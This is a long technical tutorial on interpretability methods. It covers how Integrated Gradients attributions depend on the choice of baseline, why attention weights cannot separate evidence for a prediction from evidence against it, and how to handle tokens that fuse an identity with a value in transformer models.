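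Because IG averages gradients along the path from baseline to input, the sign of a feature's score may not match the effect of removing that feature. Take F = x₁ − 2x₁x₂, with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = x₂ = 1. The score of x₁ is 0, but resetting x₁ to 0 raises the output from −1 to 0. With 1.5 in place of 2, x₁ scores +0.25, yet resetting it still raises the output, from −0.5 to 0. The positive score comes from the early part of the path, where x₂ is small and increasing x₁ raises the output.

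How often this happens depends on the model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) tested IG and several related methods by removing features and measuring the change in output. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, removing pixels with negative scores raised the output, as the signs predicted. In Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting signs. That result concerns individual pixels in an image model, but it is a reason to test the signs from a transformer before relying on them.

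### A change of baseline

In the previous section, we worked through F = x₁x₂ − x₃ at the input (2, 1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0, 0). Now suppose we use (1, 0, 2) as the baseline. The output there is −2, so the change to explain is 3 instead of 1. The path consists of the points (1 + α, α, 2 − α), which gives average gradients of 0.5 for x₁, 1.5 for x₂ and −1 for x₃.

| Feature | Displacement from (0, 0, 0) | Path-averaged gradient | IG score | Displacement from (1, 0, 2) | Path-averaged gradient | IG score |
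|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0.5 | +1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| x₃ | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sum | | | 1 | | | 3 |

The score of x₃ changes from −1 with the first baseline to +1 with the second, even though its gradient is −1 everywhere. Raising x₃ always lowers the output, and lowering it raises the output. The sign changes because x₃ is above its value in the first baseline but below its value in the second.

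The sign of an attribution depends on the baseline. Suppose a model lowers an applicant's credit score by one point for every $1,000 of debt. For an applicant who owes $5,000, debt gets an attribution of −5 if the baseline applicant has no debt, and +5 if the baseline applicant owes $10,000. Both attributions are correct. The +5 means that this applicant scores higher than the baseline applicant because they owe less, not that more debt would raise their score.

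### Contribution and sensitivity

Ancona and colleagues distinguish between global attribution, which measures a feature's contribution relative to a baseline, and local attribution, which describes how the output responds to very small changes around the input. They illustrate it with a model of someone's capital in ten years,

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar is far better spent on the second investment. But if the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. The ranking reverses because the two calculations answer different questions: where to invest next, and where the money came from.

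An IG score is the path-averaged gradient, which measures sensitivity per unit of change, multiplied by the displacement. In the table, the path-averaged gradient of x₃ is −1 for both baselines, which correctly shows that raising x₃ lowers the output. The IG score shows the effect of the actual change in x₃ from its baseline. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the documentation of a widely used software library, calls attributions that include the displacement global and those that omit it local. The library's multiply_by_inputs option controls which kind it computes.

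The label "local" is slightly imprecise, because the path-averaged gradient covers the whole path. In the earlier example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), it was 0.5, even though small changes to the input don't affect the output. It can also change with the baseline, as it does for x₂ in the table. And it lacks completeness, so one can't treat it as a share of the output.

Sarpong and Commey report that some published papers interpret a feature's score as the change in the prediction when that feature increases by one unit. This interpretation is wrong for x₃ with the second baseline in the table, where x₃ scores +1 but raising it by one unit lowers the output by 1.

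Sensitivity can be useful when a feature has a small displacement. Nelson uses it to look for species that are scarce in a sample but whose abundance strongly affects the model. For a token, however, the path-averaged gradient is a vector with one number per embedding coordinate. Adding up these numbers gives the effect of raising every coordinate equally, which doesn't correspond to any particular change in abundance. It makes more sense to divide the token's score by the length of its displacement, which gives the average effect per unit of movement in the direction the token moved.

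### Cause and effect

Even within a model, a part with a large contribution doesn't always matter for the task. Chen and colleagues used their own method to divide GPT-2's output among its internal components. Their prompts were unfinished sentences that introduce two people, Alice and Bob, and stop just as Bob gives a drink to someone, so the correct next word is "Alice". Components in the first layer received a lot of credit, but they received about as much on matched prompts without this task, so they behaved like a constant offset. The components that earlier experiments had identified as causes of the answer received less credit on the matched prompts. One can check for such an offset by repeating an attribution on a matched input without the task.

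A score's sign is even weaker evidence about causes outside the model. Suppose a species of gut bacteria gets a negative score on the margin for inflammatory bowel disease minus "healthy". Its abundance then pushed the model's output towards "healthy". The species might protect the gut, or it might be killed off by the disease or by a drug that patients take. A model trained to tell patients from healthy people could learn the same pattern in all three cases, and the species could get the same score.

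Sarpong and Commey found published claims that a feature's score shows its importance for the underlying phenomenon. They argue that no standard attribution method supports such claims without strong assumptions about how the data arose. Nelson warns against reading the gut model's scores as biological causes, and says causal claims would need independent groups of patients, perturbation experiments and biological follow-up.

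## Why can attention weights not separate evidence for from evidence against?

An attention weight sets how much one position takes from another. Whether this raises or lowers the output depends on the vector that the position receives and on what the later layers do with it. The argument follows the order in which a transformer computes attention:

1. The softmax exponentiates the query-key scores before scaling them to sum to one, so even a very negative score becomes a positive weight.
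2. Multiplying a value vector by a positive weight can shrink it but can't reverse its direction.
3. The value vectors come from their own learned matrix. Two tokens with equal weights can therefore have value vectors that point in opposite directions.
4. The later layers and the output layer determine which directions raise the logit margin and which lower it.

Take our film review again, and suppose that a model with a single attention layer gives "dull" a weight of 0.6 and "wonderful" a weight of 0.4. At full weight, the value vector of "dull" would change the margin by −2 and that of "wonderful" by +1. Together they contribute

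0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × (+1) = −0.8.

Now change the sign of every number in the value matrix, which reverses both value vectors. The queries and keys stay the same, so the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4, but the total becomes

0.6 × (+2) + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.8.

"Dull" now pushes the model towards "positive", and a heatmap of the attention weights looks exactly as it did before.

In a deeper model, reversing the value vectors in one layer would also change the attention weights in later layers. But at any depth, swapping the output layer's parameters for "positive" with those for "negative" changes the sign of the margin for every input. The attention weights stay the same, because the model computes them before the output layer. Any explanation built from attention weights alone is therefore identical for two models that always make opposite predictions. This includes attention rollout, which multiplies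 the attention matrices of successive layers. The IG scores for the margin would all change sign, as they should.

A weight near zero means only that the position takes almost nothing from that token, so a token needs a substantial weight to oppose the prediction strongly. A low weight is therefore not a sign of opposition, even though "wonderful" has the lower weight in the first version of the example and does oppose the prediction.

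Trained models might still attend mostly to evidence for their predictions. If they did, treating a high weight as support would usually be correct.

### How often does the top feature count against the prediction?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked this for nine explanation methods on six tasks, ranging from sentiment analysis to answering questions about images. Their test looks only at the feature with the largest score, ignoring signs. It removes that feature and measures

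ΔC = confidence before removal − confidence after removal,

where confidence is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. If the feature had a positive score, ΔC should be positive, and if it had a negative score, ΔC should be negative. When the signs disagree, the explanation fails. Removing part of an input can produce something unlike the training data, so Liu and colleagues removed each feature in three ways and averaged the results. They deleted it, set the attention to it to zero, or replaced it with a mask token (a vector of zeros for image regions).

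Raw attention weights are always positive, so they cannot show that a feature counts against the prediction. Removing the most attended feature made the model more confident in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on AgNews articles and 40% on the image questions of VQA 2.0. In one Yelp review that the model classified as negative, "good service" and "horrible garbage" both had positive weights, although they pushed the prediction in opposite directions.

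Multiplying each attention weight by the output's gradient for that weight nearly eliminated the failures. In our example, the gradients of the margin are −2 for "dull" and +1 for "wonderful", so the products are −1.2 and +0.4, exactly what each word contributes. Liu and colleagues also tested each half of the gradient's information separately:

| Score | Yelp | AgNews | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
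| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

They concluded that a method needs to identify signs. The table supports this but also shows that the missing sign is only part of the problem. Scores based on the absolute gradient are never negative, so, like raw attention, they always mark the top feature as supporting the prediction. Their failure rate can be lower than raw attention's only because they rank a different feature first. With one attention weight per feature, using only the gradient's sign keeps the same top feature and changes only the predicted direction. The absolute gradient did slightly better than the sign on two of the datasets and much better on AgNews.

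The feature with the largest raw attention weight is often not the one that most affects the output. A token can have a large weight and hardly any effect, in which case removing it may slightly raise or lower the model's confidence. Features with large effects probably tend to support the predicted class, since the model would otherwise have predicted something else.

The test suits attention × gradient particularly well because the product is a linear estimate of the effect of setting an attention weight to zero, which is one of the three ways the test removes a feature. I expect the method's lead would shrink with other kinds of removal.

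IG was not the best method. It failed in 4% of cases on BUTD, a model for image questions, and in 23% on a convolutional text model with attention. The averages over all datasets are more worrying for anyone who wants to use it on a transformer:

| Method | Other attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Gradient × input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
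| IG | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | not tested | 21.2% |

On the transformers, IG's signs were only slightly more reliable than those of random scores. Depth may be part of the reason, since almost every method failed more often when Liu and colleagues added layers to their text models. The test also measures something somewhat different from IG. An IG score is a feature's share of the output's change from a baseline, while the test checks how the output changes when the feature is reset. As we saw with x₁ − 1.5x₁x₂, resetting a feature with a positive score can raise the output, and the test counts this as a failure.

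The transformer results come from only two models, VisualBERT and LXMERT, which both answer questions about images, so the results may not carry over to text classifiers or to the gut model. Still, they show that a method can produce negative scores without getting the signs right.

### What the defenders of attention have shown

Researchers were debating whether attention explains predictions before anyone tested whether it separates evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied mostly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explained predictions, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. They found that neither was consistently true.

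Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between attention and gradients averaged about 0.44 on long film reviews, 0.35 on single sentences from reviews, and only 0.07 on newsgroup posts about baseball. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 in a simpler model that processed each word separately. Agreement was therefore weaker where the vectors receiving attention already contained information from neighbouring words, as they do in a transformer after the first layer.

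Jain and Wallace took the absolute value of each gradient. When they left a word out, they measured how much the output changed but not in which direction. Their results therefore concern only how important each word is, which attention weights are better suited to measuring.

In their other experiment, they looked for alternative weights that would barely change the prediction. In one negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the model attended strongly to "waste". They found a set of weights that emphasised quite different words, such as "was", and the model's output was still 0.01, where 0 means negative. Someone reading a heatmap of these weights would explain the same prediction differently.

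Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on agreement but objected to this second experiment. A trained part of the network computes the weights, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for each text without showing that any model would produce the replacements. They had acknowledged that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that people offer attention as one possible explanation, so the existence of another doesn't make it false.

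They then trained whole models to match the original predictions using different attention weights. This worked, but the weights could not differ as much from the originals as in Jain and Wallace's experiment without changing the predictions. They also found that some of the datasets were poor tests of attention. On AgNews, forcing the model to attend equally to every word lowered its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

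In their most persuasive experiment, they trained a simple network that scored each word without seeing its neighbours and combined the scores using different sets of weights. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the recurrent network's attention weights, and only 0.700 with weights from the model trained to attend differently. The recurrent network's weights beat those alternatives on three of the four datasets and tied on the other. They were evidently higher on words that were useful outside the model that had learned the weights.

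This is good evidence that attention weights can contain information about importance, but not that they contain signs. The simple network learned on its own whether each word counted for or against a positive review, and used the attention weights only to set how much each word counted.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that nobody should treat attention as the only true account of a prediction. Researchers still use it in this more modest way. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation of a model's predictions about which statutes are relevant. It checks this explanation by removing the most attended sentences and measuring how the predictions change.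 Using attention this way is sensible as long as one includes such a check.

Attention weights directly show where each position gets its information. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) reviews research which found that early layers of a language model tend to attend by position, and middle layers follow grammatical structure most closely. Some of BERT's attention heads, the parallel attention computations within a layer, consistently attend to a word at a fixed distance or in a particular grammatical relation. These patterns are useful for studying how a model processes language, and signed scores for the input words wouldn't reveal them.

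Similar attention weights can precede opposite outputs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined language models that had been told not to use a certain word. Just before the models chose their next word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when they went on to use it and 0.012 when they avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages over heads and layers could hide differences between individual heads, but they don't indicate whether the model would obey.

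### Giving attention a sign

The fix that takes the least compute is attention × gradient, which needs only one backward pass. A gradient at a single point describes the effect of small changes, so this method can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Its scores also don't generally add up to a change in output.

Some versions discard the sign again. Eggen and colleagues, like the earlier method Grad-SAM, set all negative gradients to zero before multiplying because they want to capture only what promotes a class. In our example, "wonderful" would keep its +0.4, but "dull" would get 0 instead of −1.2 and look irrelevant. Repeating the calculation for the reversed margin, "negative" minus "positive", recovers the missing evidence in this case, since "dull" then gets +1.2.

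#### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add a sign without using gradients. They start from the fact that an attention layer's output at position i, written oᵢ, is a sum of vectors. Each token j supplies its value vector, converted by the head's output matrix into a vector ṽⱼ and multiplied by the attention weight αᵢⱼ. The token's contribution weight is the share of the output that this vector accounts for, measured along the output's own direction:

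cᵢⱼ = ⟨oᵢ, αᵢⱼṽⱼ⟩ / ‖oᵢ‖² = αᵢⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ).

The angle brackets denote a dot product and the double bars a vector's length. The second form splits the contribution weight into the attention weight, the relative length of the token's vector, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. The first two factors can't be negative, so the sign comes from the cosine. A token reinforces the layer's output if its contribution weight is positive and opposes it if the weight is negative. The contribution weights sum to one over all the tokens and heads that make up the output.

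However, this sign is relative to the layer's output and not to a class. Suppose the output is a single number, the −0.8 from our example. "Dull" supplies −1.2 of it and "wonderful" +0.4, so their contribution weights are

−1.2 / −0.8 = +1.5 and +0.4 / −0.8 = −0.5.

"Dull" has a positive contribution weight although it lowers the margin. If we reverse the value vectors, the weights are still +1.2 / +0.8 = +1.5 and −0.4 / +0.8 = −0.5. Unlike attention weights, contribution weights show that the two words oppose each other, but they can't show which one favours "positive". To find out, we would have to measure each vector along the direction that raises the margin. This is fairly simple in the last layer, but in earlier layers that direction depends on all the computation that follows.

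Cunningham and Cirone tested their measure, contribution weights, on four language models with roughly seven or eight billion parameters. They ranked the tokens by importance, set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. If a ranking is good, removing the top tokens should harm prediction a lot and removing the bottom ones should harm it little. Contribution weights did better than attention weights on both tests, for every model and at every removal rate. They also did better than two measures that multiply attention by the length of the value vector but ignore its direction. The ranking used the absolute value of each contribution weight, so the experiment confirms that direction helps to measure importance but did not test the signs.

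Language models often give the first token a great deal of attention even when it carries little meaning, a pattern known as an attention sink. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token's value vectors tended to point away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' value vectors had an average cosine of about +0.2 with one another. In this model, then, the token with the most attention often contributes in a direction opposed to the rest. Shrinking the first token's value vectors towards zero made the model's predictions steadily worse, so this opposition has a function. Cunningham and Cirone suggest that it cancels the combined effect of many small attention weights that would otherwise hurt the model's predictions.

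#### Integrated Gradients combined with attention

Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, combine IG with attention gradients in a method called Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients. They argue that ordinary IG misses how relevance develops between layers. IG does not show this development, but its attributions do reflect the computation in every layer, because the gradient of the output with respect to the input embeddings passes through all of them.

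Their method works in four stages:

1. It applies IG to the vectors entering each layer, instead of only to the input embeddings, and adds up the coordinate scores to get one signed relevance score per position.
2. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight.
3. It rescales the relevance scores, multiplies them by the attention gradients and averages over heads.
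4. It adds an identity matrix to represent the connections that carry each vector past the attention step, rescales the rows, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

The final map has positive and negative entries, which Mersha and Kalita interpret as support for the class and opposition to it. The IG scores in the first stage do have this meaning, although a position in a later layer also contains information from other words. But the multiplication in the third stage can make opposition look like support. Suppose a token lowers the class score and has a relevance of −0.5, and attending to it more would lower the score further, so the attention gradient is −2. Both values indicate opposition to the class, yet their product is +1. Multiplying matrices across layers can turn pairs of negative values into positive ones in the same way.

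The parameter λ controls how the product is mixed with the plain IG scores. In Mersha and Kalita's formula, λ = 1 gives the plain scores zero weight and leaves only the product, although they describe this setting, which they used in all their experiments, as a balance between the two sources of information. They also acknowledge that the method preserves total relevance only approximately, so the final scores lack IG's completeness.

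On film reviews, the method's highest-ranked words matched the words that human annotators had marked as reasons better than the other methods' did. An image test measured how quickly the model regained confidence in its prediction as patches were inserted in order of importance. The method scored 0.617 and IG scored 0.473 (higher is better). When patches were deleted instead, the method scored 0.215 and IG scored 0.346 (lower is better). These results suggest that the method ranks features well. But the model may not have used the words that annotators marked, and none of the tests checked whether features with negative scores lowered the class score.

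In the sentence "This movie was absolutely amazing", IG gave moderately negative scores to "this" and "movie" and a large score to [CLS]. The combined method concentrated on "absolutely" and "amazing", which is easier to read. Testing whether it is also more accurate would require changing the words and seeing how the model's output changes. With 50 steps and the twelve layers of the smaller BERT, the combined method takes about 600 gradient computations, compared with 50 for ordinary IG.

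*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) treats a single attention weight as the output to explain and uses IG to find which earlier parts of the model caused it. The vector at each position is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier components. The paper's method, ACC++, splits each of these outputs into pieces along the directions that the attention head responds to, and uses IG to score how much each piece affected the weight. It then removes the pieces one at a time, highest-scoring first, and recomputes the weight after each removal until it falls below a threshold.

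ACC++ applies IG to the weight after the softmax, because the weight depends on a token's score relative to the other tokens' scores. A piece that raises every token's score by the same amount has no effect on the weights, just as a word that raises every logit equally has no effect on the prediction. An earlier version of the method used a linear approximation in place of the softmax and picked up many irrelevant parts. On sentences in which GPT-2 must predict which of two people receives something, the earlier version traced an average of 639 connections between components, and ACC++ traced 154. The removal step also checks that the attention weight falls without the selected pieces, which the combined method does not do.

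A positive score in this analysis means that something made the head attend more to a token, whether or not that supported the prediction. In our example, suppose an earlier component shifts 0.1 of the attention from "wonderful" to "dull". The component's score for the attention weight on "dull" is positive, but the shift changes the margin by 0.1 × (−2) − 0.1 × (+1) = −0.3.

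## How should a token made of several parts be handled?

A species token in the gut model is the sum of a vector S for the species and a vector A for its abundance, so a single score for the token could reflect either vector. Nelson keeps S fixed and changes only A between the baseline and the input. The justification depends on how gradients pass through a sum.

### Adding an identity and a value

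The transformer layers receive only the total, T = S + A. Raising one coordinate of S by 0.01 changes T in exactly the same way as raising that coordinate of A by 0.01, so it also has the same effect on the output F:

∂F/∂S = ∂F/∂T = ∂F/∂A.

This is true at every point on the path, so S and A have the same path-averaged gradient, G. Coordinate by coordinate, their IG scores are

IG_S = (S − S′) × G and IG_A = (A − A′) × G.

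Only the displacements differ, so how credit is divided between the species and its abundance depends on how far each is from its baseline value. The person running the analysis chooses both baseline values.

Nelson's source-derived baseline keeps the species vector and replaces the abundance vector with A₀, the vector the model produces for an abundance of zero. The baseline token is T′ = S + A₀, and its displacement is

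T − T′ = (S + A) − (S + A₀) = A − A₀.

The species vector cancels, so its score is zero and the whole token score is attributed to the abundance. The result is the same whether the software applies IG to T or treats S and A as separate inputs.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the choice matters. Let F(T) = T², S = 2 and A₀ = 0.5. A species absent from the sample has A = 0.5. Suppose a species that is present has A = 1.

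| Species | Baseline token | Path-averaged gradient | Score of identity | Score of value | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent (A = 0.5) | S + A₀ = 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absent (A = 0.5) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Present (A = 1) | S + A₀ = 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Present (A = 1) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

With the all-zero baseline, a species that isn't in the sample gets a score of 1.25 for its abundance and 5 for its identity. When the species is present, its identity score rises to 6, although its identity vector hasn't changed. These scores satisfy completeness, but they measure the effect of adding a whole token where there was none. That never happens in the gut model, where every sample has a token for every species. Nelson also warns that the all-zero vector may be off-distribution.

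The all-zero baseline also makes the scores depend on the boundary between S and A, which is partly arbitrary. Adding 0.5 to every species vector and subtracting 0.5 from every abundance vector leaves all the tokens and predictions unchanged. But the present species now has S = 2.5 and A = 0.5, so the all-zero baseline gives 7.5 to its identity and 1.5 to its value, instead of 6 and 3. Two trained models could therefore make the same prediction on every sample and still get different scores. The source-derived baseline gives 2.75 to the value in both cases, because A − A₀ doesn't change.

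### What the zero for identity means

The model can still use the species when the identity score is zero. If S in the example is −2 instead of 2 and the abundance vectors stay the same, the token moves from −1.5 to −1, the output falls from 2.25 to 1, and the value scores −1.25 instead of +2.75. If F is the disease margin, the same change in abundance counts for the disease in one species and against it in another.

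Expanding the square shows where this comes from:

(S + A)² − (S + A₀)² = 2S(A − A₀) + (A² − A₀²).

For S = 2 and A = 1, the two terms are 2 and 0.75. The first depends on both the species and the abundance, but Integrated Gradients with the source-derived baseline attributes all of it to the abundance. This is reasonable for measuring how a species' abundance affected the prediction, but it can't measure how much the model relies on species identity. To test that, one can shuffle the species vectors among the tokens and measure how much worse the predictions become.

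Moving the identity to a baseline value as well does not solve this. Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, studied transformers for single cells, whose tokens combine a gene's identity with its expression (level of activity). Some of their control models received randomised gene identities on every forward pass, so the identity vectors carried no information. IG still gave identity 75–95% of the attribution.

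Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the prediction error grew when they permuted the gene identities within a cell or set all the expression values to a constant. The IG shares did not match these increases. As they point out, IG and the error test measure different things, because a prediction can change without getting worse. But the control models alone show that the identity's share of the attribution is a poor measure of the information it carries.

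A value score can also reflect both whether something is present and how much of it there is. For single cells, presence may matter more. Zhang and colleagues gave every detected gene in a cell the same expression value and trained a new cell-type classifier on the resulting representations. In two pretrained models, scGPT and scFoundation, the classifier kept 98–101% of its advantage over a classifier trained on cells with permuted gene identities.

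If the gut model works similarly, much of a species' abundance score may come from the step from absent to barely present. One could check this by running IG in two stages, first from zero to a fixed low abundance for every species present, then from there to the actual abundances. Across all species, the scores from the two stages add up to the full change in output, but a single species' two scores may not add up to its score on the direct path.

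Some models have no token for "absent" to use as a baseline. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave scGPT only the genes that a cell expressed. One alternative is to use values from another cell. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025) does this to explain why a cell activates a concept inside a model. It finds the most similar cells that don't activate the concept, replaces one gene's expression at a time with the expression in such a cell, and averages the change in activation over several of these cells. This is ablation rather than IG, but it also keeps the gene and changes only its value.

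### Tables

FT-Transformer, the model for ordinary tables that Nelson uses as a comparison, has the same structure. Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, define the token for a numerical column j as

Tⱼ = bⱼ + xⱼWⱼ,

where xⱼ is the number in the table and bⱼ and Wⱼ are vectors that the model learns for that column. The vector bⱼ plays the part of the species. Setting xⱼ to zero leaves bⱼ alone, so the source-derived baseline is bⱼ and the displacement is xⱼWⱼ. Gorishniy and colleagues found that the model needs these fixed vectors to perform well, even though they would score zero here.

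This case is simpler than the gut model because the token changes in proportion to xⱼ. Halfway along the path, the token is the one for xⱼ/2, so every intermediate point corresponds to a possible number. The chain rule gives ∂F/∂xⱼ = Wⱼ · ∂F/∂Tⱼ. Summing a token's coordinate scores therefore gives the same result as applying IG to the raw number with a baseline of zero.

The meaning of a zero depends on how one prepares the data. For two of their datasets, Gorishniy and colleagues subtracted each column's mean, so a zero in those columns stands for an average value. The score then explains the difference from the average, and comparing with a true zero requires converting that zero to the new scale first.

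Columns of categories, such as occupation, need a different baseline. Each of their tokens is the sum of bⱼ and a vector the model looks up for the category. No category corresponds to zero, and the model never receives bⱼ on its own, so one has to choose a reference category, such as the most common occupation. The score is then relative to that category.

### Words, positions and segments

Each BERT token is also a sum of a word vector, a position vector and a segment vector, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second text. The Captum tutorial *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* applies IG to a version of BERT that answers a question about a passage by predicting the first and last words of the answer within it. The example question is "What is important to us?"

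The tutorial's first analysis replaces the words with [PAD], the token that fills unused space in a text, and leaves the positions and segments alone. The baseline for the word at position 12 is therefore [PAD] at position 12 in the same segment. This is a source-derived baseline, with [PAD] in the role of zero abundance. (Whether [PAD] is a good stand-in for a missing word is a separate question.)

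The tutorial differs from Nelson's derivation in applying IG after BERT normalises the sum of the three vectors. The normalisation depends on the whole sum, so the position vector doesn't cancel exactly from the displacement. Captum's second BERT tutorial avoids this by interpolating the word embeddings before the model adds the other two vectors.

The first tutorial also scores all three sources in one analysis. Its baseline sets every word except the special markers to [PAD], and every segment and position to the first one. All three then move to their actual values together. Since the model adds their vectors, they share the same gradient, and their scores again differ only through their displacements. The baseline is also a strange input, because BERT never receives a text in which every token is in the first position. A code comment lists shuffled positions as a possible alternative.

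For the end of the answer, the word "kinds" scores 0.49 for its word vector and 0.85 for its position vector. This doesn't mean that its position mattered more, because the tutorial divides each source's scores by their own Euclidean norm. The segment scores are wrong because the code pairs the highest-ranked segment tokens with scores from the word list, so the segment and word columns contain identical numbers.

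Nelson writes that, as far as the author knows, nobody had "explicitly derived or documented" earlier uses of IG on tabular transformers with tokens of this kind. This is only partly right, because Gorishniy and colleagues applied IG to FT-Transformer in 2021 to rank columns by importance. On a dataset of California house prices, their ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with one obtained by shuffling each column, compared with 0.81 for a ranking by averaged attention weights. Captum's tutorials also document changing one source while fixing the others, though for text. Nelson's contribution is to derive the baseline from how the model builds its tokens and to explain why the fixed part scores zero.

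### Fusion that is not a sum

Equal gradients are a special property of addition. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the fused token T. For other ways of combining S and A, the chain rule gives each source its own version of g:

| Fusion | Token | Gradient for S | Gradient for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | S + A | g | g |
| Concatenation and a linear layer | W_S S + W_A A | W_Sᵀ g | W_Aᵀ g |
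| Gating | S ⊙ A | A ⊙ g | S ⊙ g |
| Scale and shift (FiLM) | γ(S) ⊙ A + β(S) | J_γᵀ(A ⊙ g) + J_βᵀ g | γ(S) ⊙ g |

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, ᵀ marks a transposed matrix, and J_γ and J_β are the matrices of derivatives of γ and β with respect to S.

**Concatenation** places the two vectors end to end. A linear layer usually follows, which is equivalent to multiplying each part by its own block of the weight matrix and adding the results. *Modular and Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Fusion with Prompting* (Liang, Zhao and Schütze, 2022) includes a model that concatenates the same image vector to every word vector and passes each pair through a linear layer. The image vector affects every token, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients that reach it through all of them.

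**Gating** multiplies one source by the other. Suppose the output is T = S × A, with S = 2 and A = 3. If S stays at 2 while A rises from 0 to 3, A gets the whole change of 6. If both start from zero, the gradient for A is S, which averages 1 along the path, and the gradient for S is A, which averages 1.5, so each gets 3. Both results are correct, but reporting that A contributed 3 is incomplete without the baseline. Gating also means that a negative S reverses the gradient for A, and an S of zero blocks it.

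**Scale and shift**, also known as feature-wise linear modulation or FiLM, uses one source to compute a multiplier γ and an offset β for the other. For example, let γ(S) = β(S) = S, so T = S × A + S. With S = 2 and A = 3, T is 8. If S stays fixed at 2 and A starts from zero, the baseline output is 2 and A scores 6. If both start from zero, A scores 3 and S scores 5. S scores more because it also controls the offset.

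Nelson cautions that both the gradients and the appropriate baselines may differ when fusion isn't additive. But one can still build the baseline token by running the model's own fusion step with the actual S and with A₀ in place of A. In all four rows of the table, T moves in a straight line as A does when S is fixed, so the total score is the same whether one applies IG to the token or to the value.

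This no longer holds if the value passes through a nonlinear function before entering the token, for example if the abundance determines a gate that multiplies the species vector. A straight path for A is then a curved path for T, and the two analyses can give different scores. A report of such an analysis should state which vector moved in a straight line.

### Images and text

A model that answers questions about images has two inputs that both vary, so neither is an obvious one to hold fixed. Captum's tutorial for such a model moves both at once, from an array of zeros to the image and from a row of padding tokens to the question. It then sums the scores within each input and prints one total for the text and one for the image. The model combines something like gating with concatenation, because it uses the question to weight the parts of the image and then concatenates the result with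 the question's vector.

The image total can depend heavily on whether the question changes too, as in the example with 6 and 3. Changing only the image while keeping the question fixed shows what the image added once the model had the question. Changing both is appropriate for dividing the whole change in output between them.

IG seems a reasonable gradient method for these models. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to find the tokens that most influence language and vision-language models, compared IG with plain gradients and with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input. IG gave the most reliable attributions for both kinds of model.

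A sensible-looking heatmap is weak evidence that a model uses its image, though. Liang and colleagues give an example where their models correctly answer "Yes" to a question about a picture of a giraffe, and IG highlights the giraffe. They also trained one of these models with black images. It still answered 60.4% of yes/no questions correctly, compared with 64.9% for the same method with real images, so most of the accuracy on these questions evidently doesn't require seeing the picture. The black-image model did much worse on questions that ask for a number, with 15.3% against 27.1%.

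Shares for whole inputs are harder still to interpret. In *Attribution Regularization for Multimodal Paradigms*, Yerramilli, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2024) classified video clips using sound and images. By a measure based on gradient × input, their model relied 74% on sound and 26% on images. When they added a training penalty that pushed these shares to 50/50, accuracy went from 42.2% to 42.0%. The model may have learned to use the images more without becoming more accurate. Or training may have changed the gradients without much changing what the model relied on, in which case the shares were never a good measure of reliance.

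Yerramilli and colleagues point out that pixel values and word embeddings have different scales, so one can't compare their weights directly. IG scores don't have this problem, since they are all in units of the output. But each input's total still depends on its distance from its baseline, and there is no obvious way to make a blank image and a blank question equally distant from the inputs they replace.

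### Effects that need two parts together

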